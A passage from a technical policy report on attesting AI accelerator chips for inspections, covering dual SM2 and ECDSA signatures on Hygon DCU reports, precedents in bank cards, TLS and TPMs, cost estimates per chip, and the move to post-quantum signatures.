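Two valid signatures can be misleading if they cover different statements. Suppose an accelerator loads approved firmware and signs a report with ECDSA, then loads other firmware and signs a second report with SM2. Both reports are true and both signatures are valid, but an inspector who checked both signatures and compared only the ECDSA report's measurement with the approved list would miss the change.

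The simplest solution is one report with one measurement that both signatures cover. The measurement, which identifies the chip's firmware, can be an SM3 hash even if one signature uses ECDSA with SHA-384, because the chip hashes the finished report separately before signing it.

The problem is harder if one measurement is an SM3 hash and the other a SHA-384 hash. Nobody can convert one into the other, so the inspector needs a list of pairs, which requires three steps:

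1. Obtain each approved firmware file and hash it with both algorithms.
2. Store the two hashes as one entry.
3. Accept a chip's measurements only if both come from the same entry.

Listing approved hashes in pairs prevents a chip from passing with the SM3 hash of one approved firmware version and the SHA-384 hash of another, which two separate lists would allow. If the manufacturer will not release the firmware, the inspector has to trust the manufacturer that both hashes in a pair come from the same version.

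The chip must also calculate both hashes from the bytes it loads. Google's *CVE-2021-42299* reports that the firmware of Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 laptop recorded measurements for only one of two active hash algorithms, which made false attestations possible. When evaluating a dual-algorithm chip, the laboratory should therefore change the firmware and confirm that both measurements change.

### An illustration with Hygon's DCU report

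Hygon's DCU report has enough spare room for a second signature. The following design is an illustration. Hygon does not offer dual signing, and nothing in its published code suggests that it plans to.

In Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/types.rs*, the data that the SM2 signature covers includes the report's 128 reserved bytes. An ECDSA signature on P-384, a NIST curve over a 384-bit field, consists of two 48-byte numbers, for a total of 96 bytes.

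| Bytes | Current contents | Contents in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Version | A new version number, meaning "two signatures required" |
| 4–115 | Chip ID, challenge, measurement | The same |
| 116–211 | Reserved | ECDSA signature |
| 212–243 | Reserved | Zeros |
| 244–251 | Signature usage and algorithm codes | The same |
| 252–395 | SM2 signature | SM2 signature, which now also covers the ECDSA signature |

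The chip would make the report in this order:

1. It fills in the version, chip ID, challenge, measurement and codes, and sets all 128 reserved bytes to zero.
2. It signs these 252 bytes with its ECDSA device key, using SHA-384.
3. It writes the 96-byte signature into bytes 116–211.
4. It signs the completed 252 bytes with its SM2 device key.

The inspector first checks the SM2 signature against the 252 bytes as they arrived. The inspector then copies out the ECDSA signature, overwrites the original with zeros, and checks the copy against the resulting bytes. Both signatures cover the same chip ID, challenge and measurement, so they cannot attest to different values.

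The report would still be 396 bytes, and Hygon's existing software should still accept it, because the verification function doesn't check the version or the contents of the reserved bytes. Chinese users could keep checking only the SM2 signature without changing anything.

If someone removed or altered the ECDSA signature on the way to the inspector, the SM2 signature would fail to verify. But the ECDSA signature does not cover the SM2 signature, so an official who checked only ECDSA would not notice if someone had replaced the SM2 signature with random bytes.

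A dishonest chip could also revert to the old version number, leave the reserved bytes empty and sign with SM2 alone. The inspector therefore cannot rely on the version number alone and needs an inventory of the chips that must produce two signatures.

#### Certifying the ECDSA key

The inspector also has to know which ECDSA public key belongs to the chip. Hygon's device certificate has 608 reserved bytes that the HSK's signature covers, and the key would fit there because a P-384 public key needs only 96 bytes.

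Certifying the chip's ECDSA key with an SM2 signature would undo most of the benefit of signing with both algorithms. Someone who could forge SM2 signatures could write a new certificate containing their own ECDSA key, then produce both signatures on any report. To prevent this, the ECDSA key needs a certificate chain in which every signature is ECDSA, or the inspector needs to record the key in person.

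#### Adding another measurement

The P-384 signature leaves 32 bytes free, which is exactly enough for a SHA-256 hash of the firmware but too few for a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. An ECDSA signature on P-256, the smaller NIST curve, would need only 64 bytes, so the SHA-384 hash would fit with 16 bytes to spare. The chip would have to write the extra hash before making the ECDSA signature, so that both signatures covered it.

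### Precedents

Engineers have already combined Chinese and foreign algorithms in other products, mostly to make them compatible with more equipment. Few of these products require two signatures at once.

#### Bank cards

The People's Bank of China's *China financial integrated circuit card specifications* (2013) describes a bank card that supports both algorithm families. The payment terminal sends an indicator of whether it supports the SM algorithms. If it does, the card uses them. If the terminal does not recognise the indicator, it sends zeros, and the card switches to older algorithms (RSA for signatures, SHA-1 for hashing and 3DES for encryption). At such a terminal, a card with only the SM algorithms would fail the offline check, and the terminal would have to contact the bank or refuse the payment.

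Manufacturers have made payment cards that support both international and Chinese algorithms. ACS, a card maker, lists one with RSA, 3DES, several SHA hashes and SM2, SM3 and SM4, and says that China's bank card test centre certified it. Chip space is therefore not a fundamental obstacle. The catalogue that sells the People's Bank of China standard now lists it as obsolete, but the Standardization Administration of China's *Identification card* (2019), a later national standard, still calls for SM2, SM3 and SM4 in bank card chips.

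Because the cards accepted either family of algorithms, a bank could issue them before every shop had a new terminal, which made a gradual change possible. Their fallback is weaker, partly because SHA-1 no longer resists collisions. Under the 2013 standard, the strongest form of SM2 authentication covers the data that the terminal sent, which can include the indicator. This would expose a downgrade only if the RSA signature also covered the indicator.

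An arms inspectorate should copy the cards' hardware but not their acceptance rule. A shop mainly wants the payment to go through, and the bank can refund a fraudulent one. For an inspectorate, accepting a false report is worse than repeating a failed check.

#### Web servers

A web server can hold an SM2 certificate for Chinese browsers and an ordinary certificate for other browsers. Under Yang's TLS profile, a server that chooses the SM family must use SM2 with SM3 for every signature. If the server doesn't support the SM algorithms, it should choose another option from the browser's list.

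One website can therefore serve both groups of visitors, using one signature algorithm per connection. TLS 1.3 also protects the choice of algorithm from tampering, because the server signs a hash of the negotiation, including the browser's offer. This setup resembles the design with two device keys, and it shows that one machine can hold two separate certificate chains without mixing the algorithm families. It does not include a visitor who requires both signatures.

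#### TPMs

Google explains that a TPM can keep separate sets of measurements for several hash algorithms at once. The TPM registry also includes the SM2 curve, so a manufacturer can build a standard TPM with both Chinese and foreign algorithms. The laptop flaw was in firmware outside the TPM, which shows the limit of this precedent.

#### TPM and Hygon attestation combined

The closest precedent is the production system for Hygon processors that developers described for CNCF in October 2025. It combines the processor's attestation with a TPM's.

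The TPM creates a signing key that cannot leave it, and a certificate authority other than the processor's maker certifies that key. Each protected virtual machine has a virtual TPM with its own key, which the physical TPM and the authority certify when the virtual machine starts. A verifier uses this chain of certificates to check the virtual TPM's report, then compares the measurements in the report with approved values. The verifier can also collect the Hygon processor's report and combine the two reports.

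This lets a company share the root of trust between Hygon and an authority of its choice, an arrangement not found in bank cards or web servers. An inspectorate could in principle be that authority, but the purpose was to reduce dependence on a processor maker, not to detect cheating by one. The virtual TPM runs on the processor being examined, and its certificate request passes through the host's software. The account also does not specify which signature algorithms the TPM uses. The account is good evidence that two chains of trust can work together in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that they would withstand a hostile state.

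### Choosing a design for an inspection

The SM2-only design is the sensible choice for accelerators that are already installed, because inspectors can start without waiting for new hardware. Their effort is also better spent recording keys in person than adding another algorithm. If several foreign agencies need the results in ECDSA form, the inspectorate can run a gateway in its own offices.

The same two designs suit designated critical infrastructure, because an operator could breach Order No. 5 by using ECDSA inside the accelerator if regulators had not reviewed it. A gateway in Geneva would probably be outside the rule, because it is not part of the infrastructure.

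A private laboratory about to buy new accelerators has more freedom. If the agreement is meant to last many years, negotiators could ask for one report with two signatures and require both. This is the best protection against a secret weakness in either curve, provided the inspectorate certifies or records the ECDSA keys itself. Two separate reports would be an acceptable substitute on chips that use SPDM, but the inspector would have to compare their measurements.

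The separate module suits two sides that trust each other very little, as long as inspectors can visit. It is the hardest design for a host to accept, but the only one in which the host's manufacturer does not hold every key. The two sides would probably reserve it for the largest data centres.

In a reciprocal agreement, Chinese inspectors would face the same choice in American data centres, with the algorithms reversed. The simplest arrangement would be for the chips to sign only with ECDSA and for the inspectors to check the signatures with Chinese software. American law would be less of an obstacle to adding SM2, because private data centres may use unapproved algorithms. Each side could therefore begin by checking the other's native signatures, and ask for chips that sign with both algorithms only in the next hardware generation.

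## Estimating what two sets of algorithms would cost

Adding ECDSA to a new accelerator that already signs with SM2 might cost between $0.9 million and $8.2 million for a run of 100,000 chips, or roughly $9 to $82 each. More than nine-tenths of this is one-off engineering and certification, and the extra circuits cost almost nothing, so making twice as many chips would hardly change the total.

These totals are rough because manufacturers rarely publish their costs. A figure marked "measured" comes from a test of a working implementation. One marked "published" comes from a paper or specification, and is often a design tool's estimate rather than a result from a finished chip. One marked "assumed" is a round number chosen for the example, and every price below is assumed. A manufacturer could replace these with its own numbers and use the same method.

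### Chip area and signing time

Engineers measure a circuit's size in gates, a unit based on the area of one simple logic element. In both SM2 and ECDSA, the slow step is computing the point kG from the secret number k. The table gives published figures for circuits that compute kG.

| Circuit | Curves | Gates | Time for kG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 core by Hu and colleagues | SM2 only | 280,000 | 0.057 ms |
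| Faster SM2 core | SM2 only | 659,000 | 0.02 ms |
| ECDSA core | P-256 only | 1,034,000 | 0.037 ms |
| Small general core | Curves over 256-bit primes | 57,000 | 4.07 ms |
| Faster general core | Curves over 256-bit primes | 122,000 | 1.01 ms |

The P-256 figures come from *A High-Performance Curve25519 and Curve448 Unified Elliptic Curve Cryptography Accelerator* (2025), and the others come from *A High-Performance Elliptic Curve Cryptographic Processor of SM2 over GF(p)* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2019). The P-256 core is the largest because its designers wanted speed, not because ECDSA inherently needs more hardware than SM2. The P-256 core also used a newer manufacturing process than the other four, so the times are not directly comparable.

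The general cores matter most for a dual-algorithm scheme. SM2 and P-256 both use 256-bit primes, so one unit can handle both if the firmware can load a different prime, curve and starting point. Curves of different sizes can also share a unit. The 2025 accelerator uses one arithmetic unit for both Curve25519 and the larger Curve448. That unit takes up 93% of the accelerator's area, and a point multiplication takes about 10 microseconds on either curve.

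A complete signature takes slightly longer than kG because the chip must also hash the report and do some arithmetic modulo n. One modular division in Hu and colleagues' core takes 540 clock cycles, compared with 14,242 for kG. In software, *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026) ran SM2 and P-256 ECDSA 3,000 times each and measured similar times for generating keys and verifying signatures. Signing took longer with SM2, which the paper attributes to SM2's extra hash.

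The chip also needs SHA-2 beside SM3, which adds an assumed 20,000 to 40,000 gates. The estimate leaves out AES and SM4 because the chip doesn't need them to sign, and neither would change the total much. *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (2026) reports that the AES block takes up 4.75% of the cell area, or about 0.011 mm², in a chip design for Mirath, a post-quantum signature scheme. SM4 may not need new hardware. In *HI-SM4*, Chen, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it as software on Hygon's DCU and measured up to 730.88 gigabits per second.

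Gate counts are converted here into a share of the chip by assuming a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that chipmakers can print in a single exposure. In the low case, the existing elliptic-curve unit can handle both curves, and the manufacturer adds only a hash circuit. In the high case, the manufacturer adds a separate P-256 core and doubles all the new logic to protect it against side-channel attacks, which extract a key from timing, power use or radio emissions.

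| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve logic | 0 gates | 1,034,000 gates | Low assumed, high published |
| Hash logic | 20,000 gates | 40,000 gates | Assumed |
| Side-channel protection | None added | Doubles the gates | Assumed |
| Total | 20,000 gates | 2,148,000 gates | Calculated |
| Gates per mm² | 10 million | 5 million | Assumed |
| Added area | 0.002 mm² | 0.43 mm² | Calculated |
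| Share of the die | 0.0003% | 0.05% | Calculated |

Even the high estimate is about 1/1,900 of the die area, and a designer might fit the circuitry into space that would otherwise be empty. P-384 would need wider arithmetic or more passes through the same unit, but it would still take up a tiny fraction of a large accelerator.

### Fuses, a second key and longer reports

A chip can store permanent values in fuses set at the factory. One such value is a hash of the manufacturer's root public key, which the chip uses at start-up to check who signed its firmware. A second root key needs a second hash of 256 or 384 bits.

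The second device key may need fuses too. The chip could derive both device keys from the secret it already has, which needs no extra fuses, but an attacker who extracted that secret would have both keys. In the low case, the chip derives both keys and needs 256 more fuses for the root-key hash. The high case adds a 384-bit hash and a separate 256-bit secret, each stored twice in case a fuse fails, for a total of 1,280 fuses. At an assumed 10 to 50 square micrometres per fuse, the added fuses would occupy 0.003 to 0.06 mm².

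Assuming finished silicon costs $1 per mm², the circuits and fuses together add less than one cent per chip in the low case and about 50 cents in the high case.

Provisioning the second key costs more. The factory's test machine has to make the chip generate a key pair, read out the public key, and obtain and store a certificate for it. At 5 to 10 cents per second of machine time, an extra 1 to 20 seconds would cost between 5 cents and $2 per chip. Inspectors also have to record the second public key, which might take another 5 to 30 seconds per chip on a visit they are already making. At $150 an hour, that would add $0.21 to $1.25 per chip.

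The longer report would add too little cost to be worth estimating. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, so a round of reports from 100,000 accelerators would grow by 6.4 megabytes. With the circuits in the table, signing would take each chip an extra 0.04 to 4 milliseconds, and all the chips can sign at once.

### Firmware, testing and certification

The manufacturer can reuse libspdm for the attestation protocol. DMTF designed its core for embedded processors, and it needs only the most basic C headers and never allocates memory while running. The cryptography is harder to reuse because libspdm doesn't support the SM algorithms with Mbed TLS, which suits a small security processor better than the other cryptographic library it can use. An American chipmaker adding SM2 might have to write or buy the signing code, while a Chinese one adding ECDSA could use existing code. The estimate allows two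 engineer-years at $150,000 each in the low case and ten at $200,000 each in the high case.

The next step is side-channel testing, in which a laboratory records the chip's power use, emissions and timing over many signatures and looks for patterns that depend on the key. The timing leak in OpenSSL's SM2 code is a reason not to skip this step. Sharing one elliptic-curve unit between SM2 and ECDSA saves chip area but requires more testing, because changing the unit for ECDSA could introduce a leak in SM2 signing that had already passed.

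The chip then needs two certifications because neither country's scheme accepts the other's results. The example assumes that the Chinese certificate costs $50,000 to $300,000 and takes six to 12 months, and that the foreign one costs $150,000 to $1 million and takes 12 to 24 months. Both costs include the laboratory's work. These fees and waiting times are the least reliable inputs because they depend on the product, the security level and the queue, so a manufacturer should get quotations before relying on them.

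Waiting for the second certificate could cost more than the fees. Suppose each accelerator sells for $10,000, making the whole run worth $1 billion. If the manufacturer pays 10% a year for capital, a three-month delay costs $25 million, about three times the total in the high case. The manufacturer would do better to ship the chips with ECDSA switched off and enable it once the certificate arrives. A Chinese regulator might not certify a chip containing dormant, unreviewed code, so the manufacturer should ask before it finishes the design.

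### An example with 100,000 accelerators

The table adds up the cost of one report format with two signatures on a new chip. The only published input is the size of the P-256 core in the high case.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed costs** | | |
| Chip design and checking | $200,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Firmware | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Side-channel testing | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Chinese certification | $50,000 | $300,000 |
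| Foreign certification | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Second root key and equipment to guard it | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fixed total | $900,000 | $7,800,000 |
| **Costs per chip** | | |
| Area and fuses | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Factory provisioning | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| Recording the second key | $0.21 | $1.25 |
| Total for 100,000 chips | $27,000 | $375,000 |
| **Overall** | **$927,000** | **$8,175,000** |
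| Per accelerator | $9.27 | $81.75 |

For an accelerator priced at $10,000, the second algorithm would add between 0.1% and 0.8% to the price. Because the costs are mostly fixed, a company that made only 10,000 accelerators would pay $90 to $784 for each, while one that made a million would pay $1 to $12. A rule that required two signatures would therefore burden small chipmakers most.

Chip design is the largest cost in the high case, but most of the $3 million would be unnecessary if the existing elliptic-curve unit accepts any 256-bit curve. Negotiators could ask manufacturers whether it does before they argue about who pays.

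Visiting the chips may cost more than adding the second algorithm. At five minutes per key and the same $150 an hour, recording just one key from each of 100,000 accelerators costs $1.25 million. That is more than the total in the low case, and the inspectorate has to pay it whether the chips sign with one algorithm or two.

### Adding a second algorithm to installed chips

Chips already in racks need no changes if the inspector accepts SM2. If negotiators insist on a second signature, they have two main options.

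| Option for 100,000 installed accelerators | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | $0.75 million | $6.3 million |
| One external module per server of eight accelerators | $2.7 million | $24.4 million |

A firmware update looks cheaper than a new chip because it avoids the cost of chip design, which reduces the fixed costs to between $0.7 million and $4.8 million. The low case adds ten minutes of lost computing time per chip at $2 an hour, and assumes that inspectors record the new key during a planned visit. The high case adds an hour of lost time per chip and a special visit that takes five minutes per chip.

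However, many chips may be unable to take the update. The security firmware has to be replaceable, with room for the new code, and the chip needs a secret from which it can derive a second key. The SM4 results on the DCU show that computing power is not the obstacle, but they come from the cores that run customers' programs. A device key used there would be exposed to the same software that its signed reports are supposed to cover.

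An update also creates a key that the factory never certified. Signing that key's certificate with the old SM2 key would defeat the purpose, so somebody has to visit every chip. Chips with a new design can have both keys certified before they leave the factory, although inspectors may still want to record the keys.

External modules work with any server, but 100,000 accelerators need 12,500 of them. The estimate assumes $100 to $1,000 for each module, 15 minutes to an hour to install it, and $1 million to $10 million for development. At $27 to $244 per accelerator, modules cost about three times as much as adding ECDSA to a new chip. The extra cost could still be worth paying to keep the key outside the host manufacturer's control.

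### The move to post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key on every curve discussed here. It would break both SM2 and ECDSA, so a report signed with both would be no safer than a report signed with one. No such computer exists yet, but a chip bought now may still be in use when one is built.

Moving attestation to quantum-resistant algorithms is less urgent than moving encryption. Someone can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later, whereas an old attestation is useless to a forger because it contains an old challenge. Device keys therefore need replacing before a quantum computer arrives, but not decades before. Keys fused into silicon are slow to replace, though, so chip designers have to plan early.

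#### Signature sizes

NIST standardised two post-quantum signature schemes in 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, based on an earlier design called SPHINCS+, relies only on a hash function. A third scheme, FN-DSA, is being standardised.

The table shows how much larger their signatures are. The fourth column counts the two public keys and three signatures that an inspector would need for one report with Hygon's certificate chain if they already have the root public key. Signing times are relative to ML-DSA-44. Most of the sizes and all the times come from *より良いポスト量子署名アルゴリズムが待っている理由* (2026), a comparison by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

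| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Keys and signatures per report, bytes | Signing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | 64 | 64 | 320 | Not listed (0.15 for Ed25519, another elliptic-curve scheme) |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 3,792 | 3 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 9,884 | 1 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 19,065 | Not listed |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 23,632 | 14,000 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 | 51,328 | 720 |

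With ML-DSA-44, a round of reports from 100,000 accelerators would need about one gigabyte of keys and signatures, which the network can handle, and inspectors could keep the certificates between rounds. The problem is with fixed-length formats.

An ML-DSA-87 signature is bigger than Hygon's entire padded CPU report, which is 4,096 bytes long. An ML-DSA-44 signature, at 2,420 bytes, doesn't fit either. In the older version of the report, Hygon uses 336 bytes for the signed structure, including the signature, and 2,084 for a certificate. That leaves at most 1,676 bytes, which must also hold the serial number and a keyed hash. Removing the 144-byte field for the SM2 signature would raise the limit to 1,820 bytes, still 600 too few. The certificate would also have to grow. Hygon would need a new format, and the firmware, the driver and the inspector's software would have to change too.

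FN-DSA-512 has much smaller signatures than ML-DSA, but Cloudflare warns that it is hard to write a fast implementation that doesn't leak secrets through timing. That is a serious drawback when the chip's host can time it for as long as it likes. ML-DSA has a milder timing problem. It discards some signing attempts and starts again, so signing times vary, and inspectors would find it harder to detect a relayed challenge by timing the reply.

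Chip area is again a minor concern. The cells of the complete Mirath design, including its processor and memories, occupy about 0.235 mm², or 0.03% of an 800 mm² die.

#### SPHINCS+ with SM3

Chinese researchers have built a version of SPHINCS+ that uses SM3 as its hash function. *High-Performance Optimization of SPHINCS+-SM3 Implementation Based on Domestic Deep Computing Unit* reports tests of the 128-f version on a Chinese DCU. Throughput was about 2,604 times that of an ordinary processor for signing and 1,282 times for verification.

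Those gains come from handling many signatures at once, and a chip answering one challenge has to produce only one. The DCU's computing cores are also the wrong place for a device key. The result would be more useful to a Chinese inspectorate with many reports to verify.

Hash-based signatures would also spare negotiators an argument about where an elliptic curve came from, because they don't use one. A chip could use the same signing procedure with SM3 for one side and SHA-2 for the other, changing only the hash circuit. But neither government has approved that combination. The American standard for SLH-DSA does not allow SM3, and China has not yet chosen a post-quantum scheme. The signatures would also be the largest in the table, at 17,088 bytes each with the standard parameters.

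#### China's search for new algorithms

China decided to run its own competition instead of adopting the American standards. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS) launched its Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program on 5 February 2025. According to ICCS's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), the programme covers public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. The institute opened the call for public-key algorithms and hash functions on 9 October 2025 and closed it on 30 June 2026, reserving the last two months for updates to existing proposals.

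Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counted 104 public findings about the first candidates in three days that September. An AI-assisted search found bugs in the code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a 30 November report by researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities. They used Chinese AI models to help find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers.

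These findings show why a chipmaker shouldn't build a candidate into silicon yet. The ICCS has also reserved the right to modify the winning algorithms, so a chip designed around the eventual winner could still have the wrong circuit. The findings don't show that the programme is failing, because a public competition is meant to eliminate weak designs. The American search for additional signatures cut 40 first-round candidates to 14 and then to nine, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Advances 9 PQC Algorithms for Third Review*.

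In March 2026, China expected national post-quantum standards within three years, with finance and energy among the priority sectors, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* (2026). Operators in those sectors are also likely to run designated critical infrastructure, where they have the least freedom to choose algorithms. The Standard's *Chinese cybersecurity stocks surge amid growing fears about data security* quotes the security company Hillstone Networks as telling investors that the standards had still not appeared in December and that Chinese customers had shown little demand for upgrades. Hillstone's shares were rising at the time, so it had no obvious commercial reason to play down demand.

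The competition for hash functions could also affect inspectors, because the list of approved firmware measurements would need a third set of values if a new hash replaced SM3.

#### The American timetable and the extra cost

The United States is further ahead, with a 2035 deadline for making federal systems safe against quantum computers. It may face pressure to bring that date forward. The Standard reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have called on organisations to adopt stronger encryption urgently, after US security officials warned about AI-related discoveries. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) names further schemes that might offer smaller signatures, but NIST expects that round to last about two years. Cloudflare thinks they will arrive too late for the first migration, which will have to use ML-DSA. Cloudflare aims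 to complete its own migration by 2029.

A product line whose chips sign with SM2 today could therefore need three additions over its lifetime: ECDSA now, then ML-DSA, then whatever China selects. If each had the same fixed costs as the first, the manufacturer would spend $2.7 million to $23.4 million in total, or $27 to $234 per accelerator in a run of 100,000. The total could be lower, because later additions would reuse some of the test equipment and firmware, or higher, because of the larger formats.

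Negotiators could save about a third of this cost by skipping ECDSA in new designs and pairing SM2 with ML-DSA. American agencies can already use ML-DSA, and libspdm supports it with OpenSSL. If the inspector required both signatures, an attacker who broke SM2 with a quantum computer would still have to break ML-DSA. Until that attack is possible, SM2 would give some protection against an unexpected flaw in ML-DSA, which is newer. In designated infrastructure, the operator would still need a review of ML-DSA from the State Cryptography Administration, which may be reluctant to do one while its own competition is running.

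For the Chinese algorithms, the manufacturer can only make the design adaptable. It could put the signing code in replaceable firmware, include spare fuses for another root-key hash, and allow the attestation report to vary in length. These features would cost far less in a new design than a second chip, and they would be useful whichever algorithm China chooses.
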